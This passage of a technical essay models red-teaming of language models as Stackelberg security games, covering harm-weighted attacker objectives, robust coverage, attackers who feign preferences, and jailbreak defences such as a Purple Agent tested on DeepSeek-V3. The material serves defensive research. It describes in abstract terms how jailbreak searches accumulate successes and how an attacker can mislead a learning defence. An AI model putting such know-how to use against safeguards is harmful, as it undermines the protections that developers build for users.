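In red teaming, the targets correspond to kinds of attack, and the coverage of each kind is the share of attempts that the defence stops. Suppose the museum's guide faces three kinds of attack. A successful attack spoils the treasure hunt for six children if it is of kind A, two if it is of kind B and one if it is of kind C. An attack that the guide resists does no harm. The museum has a total coverage of 1 to divide among the three kinds, enough to stop one kind completely.

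The table gives the expected harm from each kind of attack under three ways of dividing the coverage between A, B and C.

| Coverage of A, B, C | Harm from A | Harm from B | Harm from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.51, 0.49, 0 | 2.94 | 1.02 | 1 |

If the museum's surrogate objective S counts all successes equally, a successful attack of any of the three kinds is worth 1 to the training attacker. Minimising that attacker's best payoff gives the equal coverage in the first row, under which a visitor who uses A causes an expected harm of 4. If S equals harm, the three kinds are worth 6, 2 and 1, and the same minimisation gives the second row. No single attack can then cause an expected harm above 1.5, whatever the visitor wants.

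Penalising the defender for actual harm does not make up for a bad attacker reward. Suppose the museum trains the two sides together, penalises the guide by the number of children affected, and rewards the attacker with 1 for any success. By Theorem 3.4, the equilibrium coverage is still one third each. The attacker uses A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, which makes extra coverage equally valuable to the guide everywhere (0.1 × 6 = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 × 1). A visitor who always uses A will cause a harm of 4 per attack, but the average in training is only 1.2, so the museum might think this guide is better than one with a worst case of 1.5.

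The museum can do better than 1.5 if it knows what real visitors want. Suppose the only real attacker is a teenager who values A and B at 2 each and C at 1. With coverage of (0.5, 0.5, 0), the teenager expects 1 from each kind of attack. The harm is 1 if the teenager picks B or C, and 3 if the teenager picks A. The usual tie-breaking rule assumes B or C, but *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) calls this rule "not intuitive in adversarial games" in a footnote. The museum can avoid relying on the rule by choosing the third row, (0.51, 0.49, 0). The teenager then expects 0.98 from A, 1.02 from B and 1 from C, so the teenager chooses B and the harm is 1.02.

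This depends on an accurate estimate of the teenager's values. If the teenager values A at 2.1 instead of 2, A is worth 2.1 × 0.49 = 1.029, just more than B. The teenager then switches to A, and the harm jumps from 1.02 to 2.94. The same happens at any value for A above about 2.08, and bilevel problems in general can have sudden jumps like this. Compared with the coverage that guards against the worst harm, this choice reduces harm by 0.48 if the museum's estimate is right and increases it by 1.44 if the teenager switches to A.

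### Planning for uncertain values

Researchers have proposed several ways to choose a coverage when the defender is unsure of the attacker's payoffs. They differ mainly in how much the defender has to know.

The Bayesian approach, which originated with the game theorist John Harsanyi, treats the attacker as one of several types and gives each type a probability. Suppose the museum thinks its visitor is either the teenager, who values the attacks at 2, 2 and 1, or a saboteur, who values them by the harm they do, at 6, 2 and 1. Coverage of (0.51, 0.49, 0) gives an expected harm of 1.02 if the visitor is the teenager and 2.94 if it is the saboteur, while (0.75, 0.25, 0) gives 1.5 for both. The first coverage, which exploits the teenager's preferences, is therefore better only if the probability of a saboteur is below one in four. At one in ten, its expected harm is 1.21, but a saboteur would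 cause, on average, nearly twice as much harm as under the second coverage.

The probabilities are hard to obtain. In *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014) point out that in counter-terrorism, estimating them can be nearly as hard as estimating the payoffs. Bayesian games are also hard to solve. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Korzhyk and colleagues found the algorithms of the time practical only for small security games.

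Kiekintveld and colleagues require less information. Their defender knows only a lowest and a highest possible value for each attacker payoff, and plans for the worst case:

1. For a given coverage, find the lowest payoff that each target could give the attacker, and call the highest of these R. The attacker can always get at least R.
2. List every target whose highest possible payoff is at least R. These are the targets that the attacker might choose.
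3. Choose the coverage that gives the defender the best result on the worst target in this list.

Suppose the museum knows that the teenager values B at 2, C at 1 and A at somewhere between 1 and 3. With coverage of (0.61, 0.39, 0), A is worth between 0.39 and 1.17 to the teenager, B is worth 1.22 and C is worth 1. R is therefore 1.22, the teenager must choose B, and the harm is 1.22. If A's value could be as high as 6, the museum would have to raise the coverage of A to 0.75, and the harm would be 1.5, which is no better than ignoring what the teenager wants. The narrower range therefore reduces the harm by about 0.28.

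The algorithm of Kiekintveld and colleagues takes time roughly proportional to the square of the number of targets. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) extends payoff intervals to games with several moves, which are closer to a conversation with a chatbot.

Planning for the worst case can waste coverage on harm that the defender can do little about. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has three targets and one guard, where the attacker's payoffs have the same wide intervals at every target.

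| Target | Defender's payoff if covered | Defender's payoff if uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 |

The maximin strategy always puts the guard at target 1, because an attack there is worst for the defender, even though the guard improves the result by only 1. If the attacker turns out to prefer target 2, the defender gets −6 when it could have had 5, a regret of 11.

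Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret that any possible attacker could cause. In their example, this gives coverages of 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22 and lowers the maximum regret from 11 to 6.2. They also use regret to decide which of the attacker's payoffs an expert should investigate further, because learning more about some payoffs would not change the decision.

Minimising regret can increase the worst harm. Suppose the museum doesn't know whether its visitor is the teenager or the saboteur. The lowest harm it can achieve is 1 against the teenager (with the tie broken in its favour) and 1.5 against the saboteur. The coverage that minimises regret is (0.6875, 0.3125, 0), which gives harms of 1.375 and 1.875, a regret of 0.375 in both cases. The cautious coverage has a regret of 0.5 against the teenager but keeps the worst harm at 1.5. A developer that worries about a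 few catastrophic failures has reason to prefer the cautious coverage, while one that wants to avoid spending too much on unlikely threats may prefer to minimise regret.

### Attackers that choose a nearly best attack

All these methods assume that the attacker picks its best target. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) let the follower (here, the attacker) choose any response whose payoff is less than δ below its best, and have the leader (the defender) plan for the response that would hurt it most. This covers several sources of error at once, such as wrong estimates of the attacker's payoffs, an attacker who misjudges the defence, and an attacker who searches badly.

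With δ = 0.05, coverage of (0.51, 0.49, 0) no longer protects the museum, because A is worth only 0.04 less than B to the teenager. Shifting coverage slightly towards A, to (0.5125, 0.4875, 0), widens the gap to 0.05 and rules A out. The harm is then only 1.025. In general, the museum can hold the harm to 1 + δ/2 as long as δ is no more than 1. For larger δ, it should use the cautious coverage, which limits the harm to 1.5.

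Gan, Han and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As δ grows, the leader's payoff never rises, and it always lies between the ordinary Stackelberg payoff and the maximin payoff. They also bound how much payoff the leader loses by being robust. Suppose that, for each of the follower's actions, the leader has a strategy that makes the follower prefer that action by a margin of at least Δ. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and δ is less than Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ. The bound does not cover the museum's game, where C can at best tie with A and B, although the museum happens to lose little by being robust there too.

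Assuming so little about the follower makes the robust strategy hard to compute, and even finding a good approximation is NP-hard in general. The strategies a leader already knows how to compute can be poor substitutes. Gan, Han and colleagues construct a game in which the ordinary Stackelberg strategy and the maximin strategy both fall short of the robust one by at least a quarter of the payoff range.

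*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) applies similar caution to games with several followers. Once the leader has committed, the followers may have more than one equilibrium among themselves. In the paper, the leader plans for the worst of these because the followers may have no reason to settle on the one the leader prefers.

### Learning the values from observed attacks

A defender can also try to infer the attacker's payoffs from its behaviour. The museum could set the coverage to (0.6, 0.4, 0) and see the teenager use B, then try (0.45, 0.55, 0) and see the teenager use A. The teenager switches where the two attacks are equally attractive. By repeatedly halving the gap between the two settings, the museum would find this point at 0.5 each and learn that the teenager values A and B equally.

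Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, turn this idea into an algorithm that finds nearly optimal coverage without knowing the attacker's payoffs in advance. The number of attacks it has to observe grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required, much as in the halving procedure. But their bound on that number grows faster than the sixth power of the number of targets, so the method could be slow when there are many kinds of attack.

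The algorithm also requires that if any coverage draws the attacker to a target, a small region of similar coverages does too. Blum and colleagues explain why with a game in which an attack on any target but one is very harmful, and the attacker chooses the harmless target only under one exact coverage. The defender could experiment indefinitely without finding that coverage.

Every observation is a real attack, which may succeed. Blum and colleagues consider the approach questionable against terrorists but reasonable for routine threats such as smuggling. Many jailbreak attempts on chatbots are similarly frequent and minor, so a developer could learn from them. It would learn much less about attackers who rarely attack but cause great harm when they do.

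Different visitors may also want different things. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, study a defender that keeps revising its strategy as attacks arrive. Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2025), in *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, add context that helps predict which type of follower the leader faces. For example, the museum might expect schoolchildren in the morning and teenagers after school. The researchers cite AI safety as one motivation and derive a measure of how hard it is to learn a good strategy from such context.

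These methods become less reliable when the attacker is also learning. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) discusses games, found by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, where the leader can learn the best commitment in a polynomial number of rounds against some learning algorithms but needs exponentially many against others. The algorithms in the second group respond to the average of everything the leader has done so far, so the leader may have to repeat each new strategy for many rounds before the average moves enough to change the response.

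### Attackers that feign other values

An attacker that knows the defender is learning about it can act as if it wanted something else. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that in a security game, an attacker can always do as well as possible by misleading the defender into playing the defender's own maximin strategy, which the defender could have computed without learning anything about the attacker.

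If the teenager imitates the saboteur while the museum is learning, the museum concludes that its attacker values the three kinds at 6, 2 and 1, and settles on (0.75, 0.25, 0). A saboteur would be indifferent between A and B, so the teenager can use B without revealing the imitation. This is worth 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 to the teenager, compared with about 1 if the museum had learned the teenager's real values. The harm also rises from about 1 to 1.5.

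Gan, Guo and colleagues propose that the defender commit to a policy, a rule that specifies a coverage for everything it might learn. The rule need not choose the coverage that would be best against an honest attacker. For example, the museum could use (0.74, 0.26, 0) whenever its attacker looks like a saboteur. A real saboteur would now choose A, so the teenager would have to use A to keep up the pretence. The teenager would gain only 2 × 0.26 = 0.52 from this and would do better by being honest. Against a real saboteur, the harm rises only from 1.5 to 1.56.

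The analysis ignores losses during the learning period and assumes that the attacker never stops pretending. Unconnected visitors probably could not keep up such a pretence, but one organised group that accounts for most of the attacks on a system more plausibly could. If the group drops the pretence, it can exploit the defence once more before the developer notices.

### Applying the model to language models

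A security game starts with a list of targets, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to attack a language model. Suppose there is a fourth kind of attack on the museum's guide, D, which harms four children, and nobody at the museum has thought of it. Every division of coverage considered above leaves D uncovered, so the worst harm under each is at least 4. Under (0.51, 0.49, 0), the teenager will switch to D if they value it at more than 1.02. A developer in this position may gain more by looking for D than by adjusting the coverage of A and B.

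*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models jailbreaking as a Stackelberg game. In each round of a conversation, the defender commits to a response, and the attacker sees it and chooses the next prompt. Since no one can list all the possible conversations, Han and Zhu explore part of the game with a search method borrowed from robot motion planning. Their defence, the Purple Agent, runs the same kind of search to anticipate attacks. It stores the prompts that produced a jailbreak in the real conversation or its own simulations, and blocks any new prompt that is very similar in meaning to one of them.

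In this model, a jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender a payoff of -1, and every other outcome gives both of them 0. The objectives are therefore exactly opposed, and all jailbreaks are equally bad for the defender. A defender with these payoffs has no reason to cover A more heavily than C, or to steer an attacker from a serious attack to a minor one. The model handles attacks that nobody has listed, but omits any difference between the attacker's aims and the defender's.

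In a language model, coverage of one kind of attack also spills over to others. The Purple Agent relies on this when it blocks the neighbours of a known jailbreak, and AdvGame's training on readable attacks gave some protection against unreadable ones. Suppose every unit of coverage the museum puts on A also adds half a unit to B. If the museum put 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, its coverage would be 0.9 for A and 0.55 for B. The harm would be 0.6 from A, 0.9 from B and 1 from C, so the worst case would fall from 1.5 to 1.

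But spillover breaks the condition behind Theorem 3.8, because the museum can no longer cover A without also covering B. An air marshal who has to fly both legs of a trip faces the same constraint. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game in which one guard must cover two targets together, and the defender would much rather the attacker hit the first than the second. If the attacker can observe the coverage, the defender should cover the pair only half the time, which keeps the first target attractive and gives the defender 9.5. If the attacker cannot observe it, then in the only equilibrium the defender always covers the pair, the attacker hits the second target, and the defender gets −2. With spillover, a developer may therefore need to know whether attackers have studied its defence.

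In simulations by Korzhyk and colleagues, when the attacker could hit only one target, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of the random games that broke the condition. It failed much more often when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once, even if the condition held.

Chatbots usually face attackers of this second sort, since a visitor can try one attack after another. If the teenager tries A, B and C once each, the total expected harm is 4.96 under (0.51, 0.49, 0) and 4 under (0.75, 0.25, 0). Steering the teenager towards B doesn't help if they will try A anyway, so the museum would do best to put all its coverage on A, which lowers the total to 3.

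A visitor can also repeat the same kind of attack. An airport attacker who meets a guard probably won't get a second chance, but a visitor whom a chatbot refuses can try again within seconds. If the guide stops each attempt at A with probability 0.75, independently of the others, there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Partial coverage therefore protects much less than the single-attack model implies, unless the developer limits the number of attempts, for example by suspending accounts.

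Successes accumulated in the same way in Han and Zhu's experiments. They tested DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with a search that favoured promising lines of attack. The table gives the average number of successful jailbreaks over five runs.

| Queries | No defence | Purple Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 |

The defence halved the number of jailbreaks at 200 queries, but the attacker's success rate against it rose from 10% of queries to about 20% as the search went on. These figures don't support Han and Zhu's description of the attacker as facing diminishing returns against the defence. At 100 queries, the defence cut jailbreaks by 62% on DeepSeek-V3 but by only 20% on Llama-3.1-70B. The attacks came from the same family of searches that the defence uses in its simulations, so an attacker with different methods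 or aims might do better.

The stability condition in Han and Zhu's model has a related weakness. A conversation is in local equilibrium if the current prompt fails and nearby prompts have a low average success rate. An ordinary equilibrium requires that the attacker gain nothing by switching to any alternative. The average can be low even if a few nearby prompts work, and an attacker who keeps trying may find one.

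## Bilevel training and attackers that are only nearly optimal

The museum had only a few ways to divide its coverage, so it could compare them by hand. A developer training a language model adjusts billions of weights in small steps, each in the direction that seems to reduce harm fastest. The right direction depends on how the attacker will respond to the change.

Write F(θ, η) for the defender's loss, where θ stands for the defender's weights and η for the attacker's strategy. F might be the harm criterion H plus a cost for needless refusals. The attacker maximises its own payoff g(θ, η), which for a training attacker is S, and its best response to θ is η*(θ). The defender's problem is then to

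minimise F(θ, η*(θ)) over θ.

### The gradient through the attacker's response

Changing θ affects the loss in two ways. It changes how much harm the current attack does, and it changes which attack the attacker prefers. By the chain rule, the full gradient is

dF/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂η)(dη*/dθ).

To find dη*/dθ, suppose that g is smooth and that nothing limits the attacker's choice. At a best response, the slope of g in η is zero. This is true for every θ, so the slope must stay at zero as θ changes:

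∂²g/∂η∂θ + (∂²g/∂η²)(dη*/dθ) = 0.

Solving for the response gives

dη*/dθ = −(∂²g/∂η∂θ) / (∂²g/∂η²).

With many variables, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a matrix.

In a zero-sum game, g equals F, so ∂F/∂η is also zero at the best response and the second term vanishes, however much the attack changes with θ. A defender can therefore freeze the attacker at its best response and still compute the correct gradient. The same is true if the attack has fixed limits, such as a maximum change to an image, as long as the attacker has only one best response. This may fail if the limits depend on θ.

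When g differs from F, the slope of F at the attacker's best response may not be zero, and freezing the attacker usually gives the wrong gradient. This can happen even if a developer starts from a zero-sum game. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) point out that many adversarial learning problems are general-sum, often because developers add regularisation and other helpful terms to one player's objective.

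### A worked example

Suppose that

F = ½(θ − 1)² + θη and g = −½(η − θ)².

For the museum, θ could be how freely the guide talks about birds, with 1 being the level that ordinary visitors like best. The attacker's effort in pressing the guide on the subject is η, and the harm is θη. Expanding g gives θη − ½η² − ½θ². The attacker cannot control the last term, so it effectively maximises the harm minus a penalty on effort, ½η². Its best response is η = θ.

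If the defender treats η as fixed, its gradient is θ − 1 + η. When the attacker responds with η = θ, this becomes 2θ − 1, which is zero at θ = ½. The full gradient also includes (∂F/∂η)(dη*/dθ), which is θ × 1. The total is 3θ − 1, which is zero at θ = ⅓.

| | θ | Attacker's response | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating updates | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.375 |
| Stackelberg solution | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 |

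A less talkative guide leaks less to any given attacker and gives attackers less reason to press. A defender that holds the attacker fixed counts only the first benefit, so it lets the guide talk too much and its loss is 12.5% higher than necessary.

Alternating updates settle at ½ only if the steps are small enough. If the defender moves by a quarter of its gradient each round and the attacker then responds fully, the distance from ½ halves every round. If both sides move all the way to their best responses, θ can switch between 0 and 1 forever.

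The defender can also easily move away from the Stackelberg solution. Against an attacker frozen at η = ⅓, the defender could lower its loss from 0.333 to 0.278 by moving to θ = ⅔. Once free to respond, the attacker would also move to ⅔, and the loss would rise to 0.5. A developer can make this mistake by starting from a good commitment and fine-tuning it on a stored set of attacks.

The whole error comes from the attacker's penalty for effort, ½η². If the same term were subtracted from the defender's loss, the attacker's best response would still be η = θ, but alternating updates and the Stackelberg solution would both give θ = ½. More generally, if the attacker's objective g equals the defender's loss F plus an extra term c(η), freezing the attacker leaves −c′(η*) × dη*/dθ out of the defender's gradient. This omitted part is large when c is steep at the attacker's best response and that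 response changes a lot with the defence.

### Freezing a language-model attacker

Wen and colleagues describe MAGIC's training as an approximation to a bilevel problem, but each update treats the other player as fixed. BETA training does the same with attacks on images. In MAGIC's formulation the attacker moves first, so the defender's update correctly takes each prompt as given. A term accounting for the defender's response would belong in the attacker's update, and it would be zero against an ideal defender, whose best reply to a prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it. Treating the other player as fixed matters after release, when the defender has in effect moved first and real attackers respond to its weights.

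Apart from a format reward for the attacker, MAGIC's rewards are exactly opposed. An attacker that has learned the format earns the same format reward for every attack, so this reward should add little to the missing term. The penalty for drifting from the starting model can add much more. It gives the attacker's best policy the familiar exp(r/β) form, where r is an attack's reward and β is the penalty's weight. If a change in θ lowers the reward of one attack more than the average, the attacker shifts towards the others. Differentiating the policy shows that the missing term is

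(1/β) × Cov(F, ∂r/∂θ),

the covariance, over the attacks the attacker sends, between the harm of an attack and the change in its reward.

Suppose the museum's attacker sends attacks A and C equally often, where A spoils the hunt for six children and C for one. Both always succeed, each success earns the attacker a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The expected harm is 3.5 spoiled hunts per attack. The museum is considering two small changes to its guide.

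| Change | Effect on harm with the attacker frozen | Effect after the attacker responds |
|---|---|---|
| Stop 1% of A | −0.03 | −0.055 |
| Stop 6% of C | −0.03 | +0.12 |

Stopping some of C increases the harm because it pushes the attacker towards A, but with the attacker frozen, the two changes look equally good. In alternating training, more of A would arrive in the next round, and the defender could then start to correct the error. But each defender update still ignores how the attacker will respond, so training can converge to the wrong point, as it did in the quadratic example.

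### Methods that include the missing term

Fiez and colleagues have the leader follow the full gradient while the follower learns faster, so that the follower stays close to its best response. They prove that in zero-sum games, every stable resting point of this process is a local Stackelberg equilibrium, meaning that no small change would improve the leader's result. Their guarantee is weaker for general-sum games, where the missing term matters most. In those games, the process converges to a stable point, and it gets close to a stable Stackelberg equilibrium if it starts near enough to one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) uses the same full gradient to train an agent against an adversary that interferes with it.

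Newer methods can be much faster. *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm* (Zenati, Muir and Youcef-Toumi, 2026) combines the full gradient with corrections based on the curvature of both players' objectives. The algorithm reached a valid local Stackelberg equilibrium in all 500 randomised trials on nonconvex problems. It took a median of 26 steps, compared with 456 for the next-fastest methods that also succeeded every time.

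These methods are hard to apply to language models because they use second derivatives. For an attacker with 7 billion weights, the matrix ∂²g/∂η² has 49 quintillion entries, so a developer would have to approximate its effect without ever writing it down. Penalty methods avoid second derivatives altogether. One version minimises

F(θ, η) + λ × (the highest payoff the attacker could get against θ, minus g(θ, η))

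over both θ and η. The part in brackets is the attacker's shortfall, and a large λ forces η close to a best response. In the quadratic example, this gives θ = 1/(3 − 1/λ), which is 0.345 for λ = 10 and 0.334 for λ = 100.

*Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) reviews recent proofs that penalty methods converge to points where the full gradient is zero. One proof requires λ to be large enough. Another assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which implies that any point with zero gradient is a global optimum. A language-model attacker that gets stuck repeating one trick probably doesn't satisfy this condition.

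*First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (2026) notes that the leader's loss can have kinks when the follower's choices are limited, because which limits bind can change abruptly as the leader's choice changes. The loss has no single gradient at a kink, so the paper measures convergence by a weaker standard that considers a small region around each point.

### Optimistic and pessimistic solutions

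So far the attacker has had a single best response to each defence. If several attacks tie for the highest payoff, the defender's problem is not fully defined until we specify which one the attacker will choose.

- The optimistic version assumes the tied attack that is best for the defender. It minimises, over θ, the lowest value of F(θ, η) among the attacker's best responses.
- The pessimistic version assumes the tied attack that is worst for the defender. It minimises, over θ, the highest value of F(θ, η) among the attacker's best responses.

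The usual definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium is optimistic, and so is the penalty method above. The method minimises over η as well as θ, so it picks the least harmful of any tied attacks.

*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* gives an argument for optimism when there is only one follower. Tied choices are worth the same to the follower, so it might reasonably pick the one the leader prefers. This is plausible for an employee dealing with an employer, but not for someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot. Optimistic problems can also be easier to solve. In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021) find an optimistic commitment quickly by linear programming, but do not know whether the pessimistic problem can be solved efficiently when the follower's responses are only approximately best.

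The pessimistic assumption that the follower breaks ties against the leader sometimes barely lowers the payoff the leader can guarantee. In the small game that Korzhyk and colleagues used to show the value of commitment, the row player leads, and its best commitment leaves the column player indifferent between two responses. The leader gets 2.5 if the column player breaks the tie in its favor, but only 0.5 otherwise. A very slightly different commitment avoids the tie, so the leader can get as close to 2.5 as it likes, although the pessimistic problem has no exact solution.

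A developer may be unable to break ties this way. If the museum's judge gives a score of 1 to any reply containing the password, the training attacker gets the same score for a leak to one child as for a leak to a whole class. The two attacks stay tied as long as both always succeed.

For safety, the pessimistic version is the better choice, because a defence should hold up against whichever of their best attacks attackers choose. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) take this approach to problems such as spam filtering and malware detection. The classifier moves first, and an adversary responds by generating new data. They report significant improvements over an existing approach.

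### Almost equal for the attacker, far apart for the defender

Training rarely produces an exactly optimal attacker, so pessimism about exact ties is not enough. In the quadratic example, an attacker whose payoff is 0.005 below its maximum can be up to 0.1 away from its best response. At θ = ⅓, this can raise the defender's loss by 0.033, more than six times the attacker's shortfall. In the zero-sum version, the loss could change by no more than the shortfall.

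The effect is larger when the attacker's payoff g is flatter around its maximum, because the formula for dη*/dθ divides by the curvature of g. When g is nearly flat there, a tiny change in the defence can move the best attack a long way. If the attacker chooses from a discrete set of attacks, it can jump from a harmless attack to a very harmful one while its payoff barely changes.

Bai and colleagues study how well a leader can do when it must learn the payoffs from noisy trials. The leader picks an action, the follower sees it and responds, and each receives a reward between 0 and 1. The leader wants the action that is best for it, assuming the follower breaks ties against it. In a zero-sum game, small errors in estimating the follower's payoffs do little damage, because two responses worth nearly the same to the follower are also worth nearly the same to the leader. In a general-sum game,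 those responses can be worth very different amounts to the leader, so small errors can do much more damage.

Their Theorem 1 shows that for any number of trials n and any learning method, there is a game with two actions per player in which the method has at least a 1/3 probability of choosing an action worth at least ½ less to the leader than the best one.

The proof uses two games that differ only in the follower's payoffs. In the table, the leader is a defender choosing between defences a₁ and a₂, and the follower is an attacker choosing between attacks b₁ and b₂. The payoffs are averages, and d is a small positive number.

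| Defence | Attack | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff, game 1 | Attacker's payoff, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | b₁ | 1 | (1 + d)/2 | (1 − d)/2 |
| a₁ | b₂ | 0 | (1 − d)/2 | (1 + d)/2 |
| a₂ | b₁ or b₂ | ½ | 1 | 1 |

In game 1, the attacker answers a₁ with b₁, so a₁ is worth 1 to the defender. In game 2, it answers a₁ with b₂, so a₁ is worth 0 and the defender should choose a₂. Choosing the wrong defence lowers the defender's payoff by ½ in either game. Bai and colleagues set d to 1/√(13.5n), which makes the games too similar to tell apart reliably in n trials. With 10,000 trials, d is about 0.0027, so under a₁ the attacker's two average payoffs are 0.5014 and 0.4986.

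In the theorem, the game can depend on n. Enough trials would show which attack the attacker prefers in any one of these games, but the theorem rules out a single number of trials that is enough for every game.

### The gap and what a defender can still learn

Bai and colleagues measure the difficulty of a game by how much the leader loses when the follower is slightly careless. Let φ_ε(a) be the leader's payoff from action a if the follower may choose any response within ε of its best and picks the one that is worst for the leader. When ε is zero, this is the ordinary pessimistic value. The gap is

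gap_ε = maxₐ φ₀(a) − maxₐ φ_ε(a).

In game 1, a₁ gives the best pessimistic value, which is 1. If ε is at least d, the attacker may also answer a₁ with b₂, which makes a₁ worth 0. The defender's best option is then a₂, worth ½, and the gap is ½. If ε is smaller than d, the gap is zero. Bai and colleagues prove that for every ε above zero, some game has a gap of at least ½.

In a zero-sum game the gap is always zero, because the follower's best response is the worst one for the leader. If the players have identical payoffs, the gap is at most ε. A large gap therefore requires objectives that are neither exactly opposed nor identical.

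Theorem 2 gives a positive result. If the leader has A actions and the follower has B, then about AB/ε² trials, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to find an action whose value is, with high probability, within gap_ε + ε of the best. The method has three steps:

1. Try every pair of actions many times and estimate both players' average payoffs.
2. For each leader action, list every response whose estimated payoff to the follower is within ¾ε of the highest.
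3. Rate each leader action by the worst estimated payoff to the leader on its list, and choose the action with the highest rating.

In the two games above, if ε is at least 2d, this method will very probably choose a₂ in both. The defender then gets ½ in either game but gives up a possible 1 in game 1.

The gap is zero if, for every leader action, the follower's best response beats its second best by more than ε. The method then comes within ε of the true Stackelberg value. A developer would have to check this condition for every defence it considers. Rewording an attack is likely to produce another with almost the same score, and such a near-tie breaks the condition even though it does no damage if both wordings cause the same harm.

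The number of trials is also a problem. With ten candidate defences, a thousand attacks and ε = 0.01, AB/ε² is 100 million before constants and logarithms, and Bai and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general. Each trial must also reveal the defender's payoff, which in red teaming means measuring the harm itself.

Gan and colleagues prove that a leader that plans for slightly suboptimal followers loses at most δ/Δ. Their proof mixes a little of a second strategy into the leader's ordinary Stackelberg strategy. The second strategy makes the desired response better for the follower than any other by at least Δ. Giving it weight δ/Δ makes the desired response lead by at least δ, so even a slightly suboptimal follower chooses it. This bound does not contradict Theorem 1, because it requires a positive Δ. In game 1, Δ is zero because no strategy makes the attacker strictly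 prefer b₂.

### What an attacker within 1% of its best score reveals

Suppose the museum scores its training attacker by success rate. One attack works 80% of the time and gives the password to one child. Another works 79.5% of the time and gives it to a class of thirty. An attacker within 1% of the best possible score (a success rate of at least 79.2%) could be using either.

If it reports the first attack, the museum sees an expected harm of 0.8 children per attempt, while the second attack has an expected harm of nearly 24. A real attacker who also cares only about success rates could easily choose the second, since its success rate is almost as high. If S were the expected harm, an attacker within 1% of the maximum would find an attack at least 99% as harmful as the worst.

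Improving the search would not fix this, because an attacker that maximised the success rate perfectly would only ever report the first attack. Even to tell the two success rates apart, the museum would need more than 50,000 trials of each attack if it wanted the difference to be twice its standard error.

A developer also rarely knows how close its attacker is to the best possible score, because that would require knowing the best attack. When both sides learn together, the attacker may fall far behind. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trains the attacker on a curriculum beforehand so that the defender does not dominate.

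With a finite list of attacks, a small enough tolerance excludes every attack except the best ones. But the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, and with infinitely many attacks there may be no such tolerance above zero. For example, one harmless attack might score 1, while for each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, another attack scores 1 − 1/k and does the maximum harm. The only best response is then harmless, but every tolerance above zero also admits attacks that do the maximum harm. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* shows that the leader's value against nearly optimal followers can differ from its value against exactly optimal ones, even as the followers' error shrinks to zero.

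## Measuring how exploitable the resulting defence is

However a developer has trained a defence, what counts after release is the harm that the worst attack can do to it. Part of that harm may be unavoidable, because no other defence within the developer's reach would do better. The exploitability of a defence is the avoidable part:

E(θ) = maxₐ H(θ, a) − min_θ′ maxₐ H(θ′, a).

The first term is the worst harm an attack can do against this defence, and the second is the worst harm an attack can do against the best achievable defence.

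When the museum divided a total coverage of 1 among three kinds of attack, it could reduce the worst harm to 1.5 spoiled hunts per attack, but no lower.

| Coverage of A, B, C | Worst harm | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.51, 0.49, 0 | 2.94 | 1.44 |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

An achievable defence also has to be useful. A guide that refuses every message never leaks the password, but the museum could not run a treasure hunt with it. Developers rarely know the second term, but they don't need it to compare two defences because it is the same for both.

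Game theorists usually define exploitability differently. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition, which is the average across players of how much each could gain, in its own payoff, by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies fixed. Some papers use the sum instead of the average. *ApproxED* (2023) uses exploitability in this sense as its main measure of how close the players are to a Nash equilibrium, where it is zero.

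If the attacker's payoff is H and the defender's is −H, a total gain of zero means the defence is the best achievable. With other payoffs, the total gain can be zero even when the harm is large. For example, if the museum rewards its attacker equally for every success, equal coverage is an equilibrium, so the total gain is zero, but the exploitability in harm is 2.5. The total gain can also be zero for the guide that leaks the password only through riddles, if its attacker isn't rewarded for such leaks.

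### Training a fresh attacker

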